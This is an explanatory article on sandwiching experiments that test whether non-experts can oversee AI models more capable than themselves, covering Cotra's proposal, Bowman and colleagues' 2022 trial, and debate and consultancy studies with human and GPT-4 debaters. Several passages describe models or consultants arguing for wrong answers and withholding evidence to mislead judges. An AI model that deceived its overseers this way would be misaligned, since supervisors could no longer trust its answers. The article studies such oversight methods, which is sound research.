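# Sandwiching experiments: whether the gap between non-experts and experts can stand in for oversight of superhuman AI

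## What a sandwiching experiment is

A sandwiching experiment tests methods for supervising AI systems. Non-experts work with an AI model that is more capable than they are at some task, and try to get it to answer as an expert would. Experts, who take no part until then, check the result. The name comes from the model's ability at the task, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Researchers run these experiments to learn in advance whether humans could supervise AI systems more capable than any human.

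### The problem of scalable oversight

Language models are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes the kind they scored highly more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. When they can't, the training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. The problem gets worse as models become more capable. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. This could make it very hard to tell whether the models were acting as their developers intended.

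Scalable oversight means supervising an AI system in ways that keep working when the system is more capable than its supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and identifies the obstacle to studying it. In 2022, no system broadly exceeded human abilities, so nobody could test a method on the systems it was meant for. Testing would remain difficult even if such systems existed, because no expert could reliably mark the answers of a system that outperformed every expert at the task.

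### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra suggested a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and some ways of prompting it suggested that it could use this knowledge, so it might have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it did not reliably give the best advice it could, because it tended to continue whatever text it received, often like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had got it.

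She called a model of this kind "narrowly superhuman", meaning that it could outdo a particular group of people at a particular task. This is a much weaker sense than the usual one, which means more capable than the best human experts. The example is useful because GPT-3 was not better than a good doctor, so doctors can judge whether the laypeople succeeded.

In Cotra's proposal, researchers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from experts, which sets the standard. They then try to match that standard with a process that less capable people can carry out. In one example she sketched, software engineers teach a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code try to teach it equally well. Another uses long answers to questions in economics or physics. In a third, people fluent in English and French teach a model to translate, and the non-experts know only one of the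 languages and have at most a dictionary for the other.

A firm that only wanted a good medical model would hire doctors to train it. Cotra acknowledged that sandwiching makes the job harder than it commercially needs to be. Sandwiching deliberately leaves doctors out of the training because no human experts could fill that role for a superhuman system.

She also wanted the tasks to be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule supplies an adequate training signal. Go is not fuzzy, because wins and losses are enough to train AlphaGo Zero, even though it plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Advice, summaries and stories have no such objective score, so the quality of human judgement limits how well a model can be trained to produce them.

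### The three roles and the rule about expert help

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles.

The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so without help they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model that does it. In the experiment, they must get the task done reliably and build justified confidence that they are doing so. The confidence matters because someone who gets the right answers but has no grounds for trusting them has not overseen the model.

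The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task needs, but its developers cannot count on it to apply them. The experts can oversee the task reliably and make an honest effort to do so. Researchers treat the experts' judgement as the best supervision anyone could give and use it only as a reference for scoring.

The non-experts may use no help or input from the experts, and Bowman and colleagues extend this rule to materials that experts have already written. In the medical case, a group of non-clinicians would have to get appropriate advice from the model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. This seems stricter than the original proposal, which listed a model that fetches and summarises relevant papers among the possible aids. The rule does not cover the model's training data, which for GPT-3 included a great deal of medical research, along with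 outdated research and uninformed posts on social media. The non-experts' job is to get the sound information out of the model. They might, for instance, ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence, though Bowman and colleagues add that this would not always succeed.

The protocol also needs a working definition of misalignment. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small-to-moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning (some further training) or a prompt with a few worked examples, can make it perform well using a moderate amount of high-quality data. The idea is that such a light intervention could not have taught the model the task, so most of the skill must have been there already. A model is misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when simply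 asked to do it, with no examples.

These definitions don't require the model to deceive anyone or pursue a goal of its own. GPT-3's tendency to imitate internet users is enough to meet them. But they do distinguish between a model that has the knowledge to give a better answer and one that lacks it. If the model lacks the knowledge, no supervisor can get a good answer out of it, and the experiment has nothing to test.

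### The inner loop and the outer loop

The experiment runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task well, check its output, adjust their approach and try again until they are convinced that the model performs satisfactorily. The experts take part only in the outer loop, after the non-experts have finished. They review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision.

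In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' findings to revise the oversight method, then run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of the type under study is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

With a superhuman system, only the inner loop would remain, because nobody could play the expert. Bowman and colleagues therefore aim for a method that lets people complete the inner loop correctly on the first attempt, without correction from the outer loop, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. Until then, the experts in the outer loop catch errors before they do any harm outside the laboratory.

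Few experiments follow the full design. Bowman and colleagues relaxed it in two ways for their first trial, in which people with a chat assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. First, participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, so the trial produced answers from a human and a model together instead of a better model. Second, the trial used an existing test with known answers, called gold labels, instead of live experts. Gold labels make scoring easy, but they don't show how much an expert could have got out of the same model.

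Other researchers have filled the three roles differently. Michael and colleagues gave the model's role to humans, mostly student debaters, who had read a story that the non-expert had not. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the non-expert is someone who wants a website but cannot specify one professionally. In the paper's larger runs, one language model plays the non-expert and another does the scoring, with some checks against real users and human judges.

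### What a task must offer

Most tasks are unsuitable for sandwiching. A suitable one has to meet four conditions.

- There is a trustworthy way to score the result, from experts or from some other source of truth.
- The model can do better at the task than the people who supervise it. Researchers can arrange this by choosing people without the relevant training, or by restricting how much time they have or how much of the material they see.
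- There is headroom. Simple methods, such as training the model on the non-experts' own ratings, leave it well short of the best possible score, and they do so mainly because the training rewards the wrong thing and not because the model is too weak.
- The researchers have a plausible and reasonably simple idea for doing better than those simple methods.

The headroom condition has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a bigger model would score higher, but a better training signal would also improve the present model considerably. In the stronger form, a bigger model would score no higher, or would stay far below the best possible score at any size. The stronger form is more interesting because it isolates a failure of supervision, and it probably resembles the future problem more closely.

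The first condition is in tension with Cotra's preference for fuzzy tasks, because the fuzzier a task is, the harder it is to find a score that everyone should trust. But tasks that are easier to score are less like the ones for which people will most need oversight.

### The methods under test

Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods, not one itself. The simplest of these methods is plain interaction, in which a person questions the model in conversation and decides what to believe.

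*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In consultancy, one AI system argues to the judge for a single answer, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also uses it as a baseline. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer to help the person judging it find errors they would otherwise miss.

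Market-making is similar to debate but has a single debater, which produces whatever arguments will most change the judge's mind. Amplification builds the answer to a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. In recursive reward modelling, people supervise a model with the help of an assistant model, which they supervise in the same way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods that break a task into pieces assume a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, although even experts are likely to disagree on some pieces.

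The last family of experiments replaces people with models. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model represents humans and supervises a stronger model, which represents a superhuman system. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one and 1 if it reaches the best performance it is capable of. Researchers also use weaker models as judges in debate and consultancy, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

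### The inference

Researchers run these experiments to support the following argument about later systems, not because laypeople need a way to oversee GPT-3.

1. The method closes the gap between non-experts and experts. With its help, non-experts get from the model what experts would have got.
2. The gap between humans and a superhuman system is similar to the gap between non-experts and experts, in the respects on which the method depends.
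3. So the method should also work when humans supervise a superhuman system.

A sandwiching experiment bears directly on premise 1. Premise 2 needs support from elsewhere, or at least from how researchers choose and combine their experiments. Cotra supposed that the tools that help the less capable group contain none of the experts' expertise, and that similar tools work in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. Under these conditions, she wrote, there is "no particular reason to believe they would not continue working" as models go from slightly below the best humans at a task to slightly above them.

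Each condition rules out another explanation for the method's success. If doctors had helped to build the tools, the laypeople might be passing on the doctors' judgement, and no equivalent expert judgement will be available for overseeing superhuman AI. If the method worked only in medicine, it might depend on something peculiar to medicine. If it worked only for people at one level of ability, there would be no trend to extend. There is some reason to expect a method to work for experts, when AI becomes more capable than they are, if it already works for people who know nothing about a subject, people who have studied it a little and people who are nearly experts.

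Cotra's version of the claim is modest. She described it as a starting assumption, said she was very unsure what work beyond sandwiching would look like, and spoke only of a short step past the best humans. Bowman and colleagues claim more. They write that if people can complete the inner loop correctly at the first attempt across many tasks, then the methods are likely to be good enough to align systems with broadly superhuman performance, "at least in some important ways". Their version depends much more heavily on premise 2.

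Cotra also suggested some checks for tasks where no expert can judge the answers. Researchers could give experts and ordinary people the same assistance and see whether the two groups produce models that behave alike. If the method works, their expertise should hardly matter. For a task such as predicting share prices, researchers could wait a year and compare the model with one trained on the actual prices. More speculatively, they could examine the model's internals to learn why it gives its answers.

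Premise 1 can fail in three ways. The measure may not track whether the oversight worked, the non-experts may already have the expertise they are supposed to lack, and the gold labels may be wrong. Premise 2 fails if the experiment is not similar enough to overseeing superhuman AI, and then even a flawless experiment would support no conclusion about superhuman systems.

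## How the gap is measured in the first experiment

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment to test Cotra's proposal. They wanted to show that two existing tasks were suitable for sandwiching. Careful people had to do badly at the tasks when working alone, or there would be no gap to close. The same people also had to do much better when they could talk to a model, because oversight methods that rely on the model's help need that help to be useful.

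### Two tasks and one chat assistant

The first task used MMLU, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Its questions have four options each and cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. On this task, the non-experts lack knowledge. One participant had to choose the legal name for a clause in a deed that allowed only single-family homes on lots of at least two acres. The participant had the model define the four options, cleared the conversation, gave it the whole question and answered correctly.

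The second task used *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension benchmark by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer its questions after reading the passage, which is about 5,000 words long. Reading it takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. The model had the whole passage in its conversation, so participants asked it for quotations and then searched the passage to check whether they were real. They had nothing comparable to check the model against on MMLU.

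The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything and could reset the conversation, which was useful because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. For each question, they chose an answer, rated their confidence on a five-step scale, and then saw the correct answer.

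### The fraction of the gap closed

These were the main scores, in per cent:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted participants, individual average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unassisted participants, majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Assisted participants, individual average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Assisted participants, majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
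| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The majority vote pools the participants' answers and gives confident answers more weight. In the best method for the model alone, the model writes out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picks the most promising attempt, and the first model answers based on it. On MMLU, the first model also gets five solved examples before it starts.

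Bowman and colleagues reported their gains in percentage points. To compare tasks whose gaps differ in size, it helps to express the gain as a fraction of the gap:

fraction of the gap closed = (assisted score − unassisted score) / (expert score − unassisted score)

The fraction of the gap closed is 0 if help makes no difference and 1 if assisted non-experts score as well as experts. Its counterpart for models, the performance gap recovered, uses the same scale. For individuals on MMLU, the fraction is (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8, or 55%. On QuALITY, it is 28.2 / 44.9, or 63%.

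With majority votes, the figure falls to 50% on MMLU and rises to 83% on QuALITY. On MMLU, voting added almost 9 points to the unassisted score and under 3 to the assisted one. The four people probably knew different things, and a vote combined their knowledge even without the model. On QuALITY, people had barely seen the story, so they had little to combine without the model. Voting added 1.4 points to the unassisted score and 9 to the assisted one.

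### The choice of baseline

The formula starts from what people can do alone. But the model could also do the task alone, and on both tasks its best method beat the average unassisted participant. Measuring from the model's best score instead gives a different set of fractions:

| Starting point | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted individuals, to assisted individuals | 55% | 63% |
| Unassisted vote, to assisted vote | 50% | 83% |
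| Best model alone, to assisted individuals | 40% | 37% |
| Best model alone, to assisted vote | 51% | 72% |

For individual participants, the choice of baseline changes which task had the better result. The result is better on QuALITY when the baseline is the unassisted participant, and slightly better on MMLU when the baseline is the model.

The baseline of people working alone shows how much the model helped them, and the baseline of the model working alone shows how much the people added. The second matters more for oversight, because someone who accepts everything a better-informed model tells them will score higher than they did alone, and so close part of the gap, without supervising the model.

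The second baseline also has a weakness, because it depends on how hard the researchers try to get good answers out of the model. On MMLU the model scored 57.2% when asked directly, 61.9% with five solved examples and 65.6% with the best method. A better method would have shrunk the participants' contribution further. Bowman and colleagues conceded that their ways of testing the model alone were relatively weak.

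A later study, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), put 396 MMLU questions to people working alone, to people chatting with a model, and to the model alone. On mathematics with OpenAI's GPT-4o, assisted people did significantly better than unassisted people but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. The fraction of the gap closed is therefore positive if the baseline is unassisted people and negative if it is GPT-4o. Much of the loss came from how people asked the questions, often leaving out information the model needed. When assisted people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of the conversations.

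In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on questions chosen to be hard for people without specialist knowledge. The 192 participants answered questions about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to it, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them.

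Recchia and colleagues went back to the 2022 data and found that on MMLU, longer conversations tended to end in wrong answers. Participants sent 4.5 messages on average when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and the difference was larger in a second dataset from the same researchers. There was no such relationship on QuALITY. To explain why the 2022 participants beat the model, Recchia and colleagues suggest that some MMLU participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

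Rough arithmetic makes the suggestion more plausible. Suppose the participants knew 43% of the MMLU answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score 57%, which matches their unassisted score. If they instead took the model's direct answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions as well, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what assisted individuals scored. Assuming 57% accuracy on those questions favors this strategy, because questions that people can't answer are often harder for models too. The participants' notes also describe cross-examining the model, such as by asking about each option separately and resetting in between. But they could have reached the same score without cross-examination, and taking the model's answers this way stops working once people know nothing that the model doesn't.

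### The dropped participants

On each task, one of the five participants did far better alone than the other four, scoring 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues left these two participants out of the results. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

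The exclusion follows from the design, which requires the model to outperform the non-experts, and both people had beaten the model's best score. But the researchers made the decision after seeing the scores, and it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Working alone, each of the two also scored higher than the assisted majority vote on their task (78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY).

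Excluding the two participants probably had a modest effect on the fraction. With all five participants, the unassisted average would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The published results don't include the two participants' scores with the model's help. If the model had made no difference to their scores, including them would have lowered the fraction for individuals from 55% to 53% on MMLU and from 63% to 61% on QuALITY. If it had lowered their scores to the average of the other assisted participants, the fractions would have been 47% and 55%.

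### The expert scores

Both expert scores come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. The MMLU score of 89.8% is an estimate for a hypothetical committee with a strong candidate for every subject. For exams with published statistics, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. For the rest, they made what they call "an educated guess".

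The expert score is in the denominator, so a wrong guess at it changes the result. Individuals closed 65% of the gap if experts would score 85% on MMLU, but only 48% if experts would score 95%. Some MMLU gold labels are wrong, so even a perfect expert would score below 100%.

The 93.5% score for QuALITY comes from an actual test of crowdworkers, not specialists. Pang and colleagues gave them 367 questions on 20 passages with no time limit, had three people answer each question, and scored the majority vote. The gap on this task is therefore between people with five minutes and people with unlimited time. Because the 93.5% is a majority-vote score, it is fairer to compare it with the assisted vote, which closed 83% of the gap, than with assisted individuals.

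Hendrycks and colleagues also gave MMLU questions to unspecialised crowdworkers, who scored 34.5%. Bowman and colleagues seem to have overlooked this figure, as they believed they were the first to put MMLU questions to people. Their own participants started much higher, at 57.2%. Had they started from 34.5% and reached the same assisted score, the fraction would have been 74% instead of 55%. A weaker group of non-experts can therefore make the same final score look more impressive, although people who start lower might not have reached that score.

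### The answers shown after each question

Gold labels are a form of expert help, which the protocol forbids. Bowman and colleagues showed them to participants anyway so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers didn't expect participants to learn reusable facts because the questions were so varied. All participants finished the assisted questions before they began the unassisted ones, so any practice effect would have raised the unassisted scores more and made the measured gain too small.

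The researchers also looked for learning within the assisted condition. Five of the eight participants improved from the first half to the second, and the average improvement was 0.7%. This is only limited evidence that participants learned little, because each half contained just 50 questions and chance alone could easily shift the average by 3 points in either direction.

Feedback can improve people's scores, but people also learn from it how often they are right, and therefore when their method is reliable enough to use. Someone overseeing a superhuman system will have to work that out without an answer key. Bowman and colleagues recognised this and planned to let participants in later experiments practise on a different task instead.

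### How much could be chance

With only 100 questions in each condition, luck in the choice of questions can move the scores by several points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard way to estimate this effect. If a share p of n answers is right, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the assisted vote on MMLU this is √(0.78 × 0.22/100), or about 4 points. For the unassisted vote it is nearly 5.

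The two conditions used different questions, so one set may have been easier, and the errors in the two scores combine. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side of the 12-point gain on MMLU, from slightly below zero to 24 points. Even if the expert score is exactly right, the fraction of 50% could be anywhere from about zero to 84%.

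The other results are firmer. On QuALITY the vote gained 36 points, also with a standard error of about 6, and the fraction of 83% ranges from about 65% to 98%. This range should be slightly wider, because some questions share a passage and so aren't fully independent. The 18-point gain for individuals on MMLU is clearly above zero even if all four participants found the same questions hard, which is the most cautious assumption. The assisted vote's 12-point lead over the best model is also clearly above zero, because the researchers tested the model on the full validation set of more than 1,500 questions, which gives its score a standard error of only about 1 point.

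Using the same questions in both conditions would have reduced the error. Some questions are hard with or without help, and Miller shows that this shared difficulty cancels out when results are compared question by question. If the assisted and unassisted results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain on MMLU would fall from 6.3 points to 4.5. Participants couldn't answer a question again after seeing the correct answer, but half of them could have answered one set of questions with help and a second set without, while the other half did the reverse.

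Each result also comes from only four participants, all from one company, and adding more questions would not make up for that. These calculations leave out how much the results might have differed with another four people.

### Confidence

Under the protocol, non-experts are supposed to reach justified confidence as well as correct answers. With the model's help, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY, this brought their confidence close to their accuracy of 77%. On MMLU, they were slightly underconfident without the model (57% accuracy) and overconfident with it (75% accuracy).

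Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and accuracy across the five steps of the scale. With the model's help, it fell from 17 to 7 points for individuals on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. This may be because participants could check the model against a text only on QuALITY.

The votes were less well calibrated. Votes at maximum confidence, nominally 99%, were right 88% of the time on QuALITY and 81% on MMLU. These made up 89 of the 100 votes on QuALITY and 84 of those on MMLU. They included about 11 of the 14 wrong votes on QuALITY and 16 of the 22 on MMLU, so rechecking only the less confident votes would have missed most of the mistakes.

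Part of the cause is that the vote multiplies the participants' probabilities together, as if they had reached their answers independently. If three people are each 80% sure of the same answer, the vote gives that answer a probability of more than 99%. But the participants had all consulted the same model, which could have misled several of them in the same way.

This happened to one careful participant, who was asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant asked the model about two of the styles as separate true-or-false questions, in fresh conversations, as others had found helpful. Both times the model credited a democratic or participative style, and the participant chose "democratic". The correct answer was "authoritarian". Asking again in a fresh conversation can reveal a mistake only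 if the model answers inconsistently.

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons not to conclude that such conversation would be enough to oversee more capable systems. Three were the confident mistakes, the dropped participants and the answers shown after each question. The fourth was the relaxed design, which used clear-cut multiple-choice questions and did not retrain the model. The fifth was that conversation brings out only what the assistant will say when asked, while other incentives or an examination of the model's internals might reveal more of the information it holds. The sixth was that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model's training had already included some similar tasks, whereas oversight will matter most when people give a model tasks quite unlike those it was trained on.

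## How non-experts are made less able than experts

Participants in the 2022 experiment lacked the knowledge to answer MMLU questions and enough time to read the QuALITY passages. Other experiments have hidden the text completely or asked people to direct the creation of a product they could not specify. An oversight method can succeed under one of these handicaps and fail under another, depending largely on whether the model can provide what the non-expert is missing in a form the non-expert can check.

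### Missing time or text

In a QuALITY experiment, anyone who has read the story is an expert. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used a time limit to keep the judges from becoming experts. They paid 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers to each question, with 90 seconds to look at the full story. Depending on the condition, they had only the story, the story and the quotations for both answers, or the story, the quotations and the arguments.

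The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and had also seemed to careful readers the most tempting alternative. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Judges also did best with quotations and no arguments on the other questions. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to that place in the story, so the quotations probably helped by making the relevant passage easier to find.

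The failure may have occurred because neither argument addressed the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument on each side and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. With only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain did not produce a benefit either.

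Judges in both studies could look at the story, so the arguments added little. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who learned about it only from the debaters. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software certified as word for word.

A certified quotation lets the judge check a claim without trusting the person who makes it. One question in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned with, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. If the story were hidden from the judge, the debater for the right answer could quote a line in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. Software could confirm that the line is in the story,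 and the judge could see that it counts against the wrong answer.

The same debater also claims that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No single quotation can prove this, but the opponent has the whole story and every reason to look for one that refutes it. If the opponent can't produce one, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. A consultant has no opponent and can leave out a passage that weakens its case. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

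With human debaters, the judges in that study were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 supplied less evidence, with about 127 characters of new quotation per round of debate against 362 from the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted had already appeared. It was also less persuasive when arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did this, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

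Later models debated better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 versions of GPT-4-Turbo's arguments and kept those that another model rated most persuasive. They again hid the story from the judges, and their software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

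These scores mean that most of the gap was closed. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues began with almost no idea of the answer, so their baseline was about 50%. The researchers estimated that someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%, which makes the gap about 42.5 points. Debate with human debaters closed 34 of those points, or 80% of the gap, and consultancy closed 56%. Khan and colleagues took 89% as a lower bound for readers of the story. Debate closed 97% of the gap if readers would score 89%, and 86% if they would score 92.5%.

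It is less clear how much of this is due to the arguments. Michael and colleagues did not test showing judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, which was the best condition in the single-turn study. The amount of quotation cannot explain debate's lead over consultancy, because consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%, against 3.5% in debates). But debates include quotations from both sides, and that alone may have helped.

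Missing text is also unusual in that the expert's whole advantage can be handed over. If a debate went on for long enough, the debaters could quote the entire story and the judge would become an expert. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues scored judges by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% would need an extra round to raise this to about 83% to make up for its cost.

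Judges in human consultancies got 74% of their answers right, but they would have scored better by immediately assigning each answer a 50% probability. Doing so would have scored −1, while they averaged −1.24. Judges in human debates averaged −0.89. The penalty for length accounts for only about 0.2 of the consultancy score, so even without it those judges would have scored only about −1. Confident mistakes pulled their average down, because a judge who gives the correct answer only 5% loses more than 4 points, while a judge who is certain and right scores 0, the maximum.

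The expert in these studies has information that the judge lacks, but no greater skill in using it. Once the relevant lines are on the screen, the judge can read them as well as the debater can. Michael and colleagues call this a "limited notion of expertise gap", and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a future model may also be stronger than its supervisors in ways other than access to information. A good result here is evidence that a method can bring out selected facts from a source that everyone could understand, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can make up for a judge's not understanding the subject.

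### Missing knowledge

Specialist knowledge is harder to give to a non-expert. A lawyer deciding whether a court may hear a piece of evidence knows the hearsay rule, its exceptions, and which of them fit the facts. A layperson can look up the rule and confirm that a quotation from it is genuine, but still not know whether the rule applies.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on this kind of handicap. In the first, participants would have done better to accept all of the model's answers. Half of them read model-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation, in effect a one-turn debate. This group was right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model. The arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

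In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and something independent to check the model against. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were the same as before. The surgery questions come closest to Cotra's original example. An expert wrote the Lojban questions. For the other subjects, experts verified the correct answers and helped to adapt existing material so that participants could not find the answers by searching for the questions.

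For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. As before, they knew the model was usually right. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them investigate that answer, such as points to look up.

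The suggested questions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with the suggestions did significantly worse in the first of two waves of recruits, but not in the second.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so a participant who accepted all of its answers would have scored 75%. To do better, participants had to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Neither group beat 75% on average, even though each participant spent about 16 hours on research.

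On average, the research even made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so what they read did carry some information about which answers to trust. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what people already believe. The participants' notes fit that explanation. One decided that a statement was admissible because it met several exceptions to the hearsay rule, and saw no reasoning that favoured the other answer. Another, working on a medical question, found nothing that "specifically disputed" the model's answer and took this as a reason to accept it.

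In a debate over a hidden story, an opponent's silence is informative because the opponent has read the whole story and wants to win. A layperson who finds no objection after 20 minutes online may only have not known where to look. GPT-4's suggested questions were supposed to help with this, but GPT-4 had itself got some of the answers wrong. For the 12 questions it had answered incorrectly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

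These results concern weak forms of help. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds, and they say that their findings have little bearing on the prospects of scalable oversight in general. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* later tested several rounds of debate on people who lacked knowledge of the topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well. One claim was that American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the rival claim was that the policy had only supported exploratory research. The debaters had no hidden story to quote from.

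Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, a significant improvement that consultancy did not produce. However, the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, and the judges as a whole started below the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing at random would therefore have gained them almost 9 of the 16 points. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, which would put the standard error of the final score at about 5 points, so that score is not clearly above chance. Another group in the same study read debates and then discussed them with other people, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% from reading alone. This makes a real benefit more likely, although the group's gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

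The main results of the debate experiments, in per cent correct, look very different depending on what the judges lacked:

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Without debate | With debate | With consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Time to read the story | 74.8 | 72.2 | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | about 50 | 84 | 74 |
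| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | The story | about 50 | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60 | 88 | 78 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Specialist knowledge | 41.3 | 57.6 | 48.8 |

The rows differ in more than the handicap. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues worked through many debates and learned the right answer after each, while those in the last row judged a single debate with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters also differed in skill. Still, the last row used much stronger models as debaters than the rows above it, and its judges were far less accurate. This is what one would expect if much of debate's earlier success came from verified quotations.

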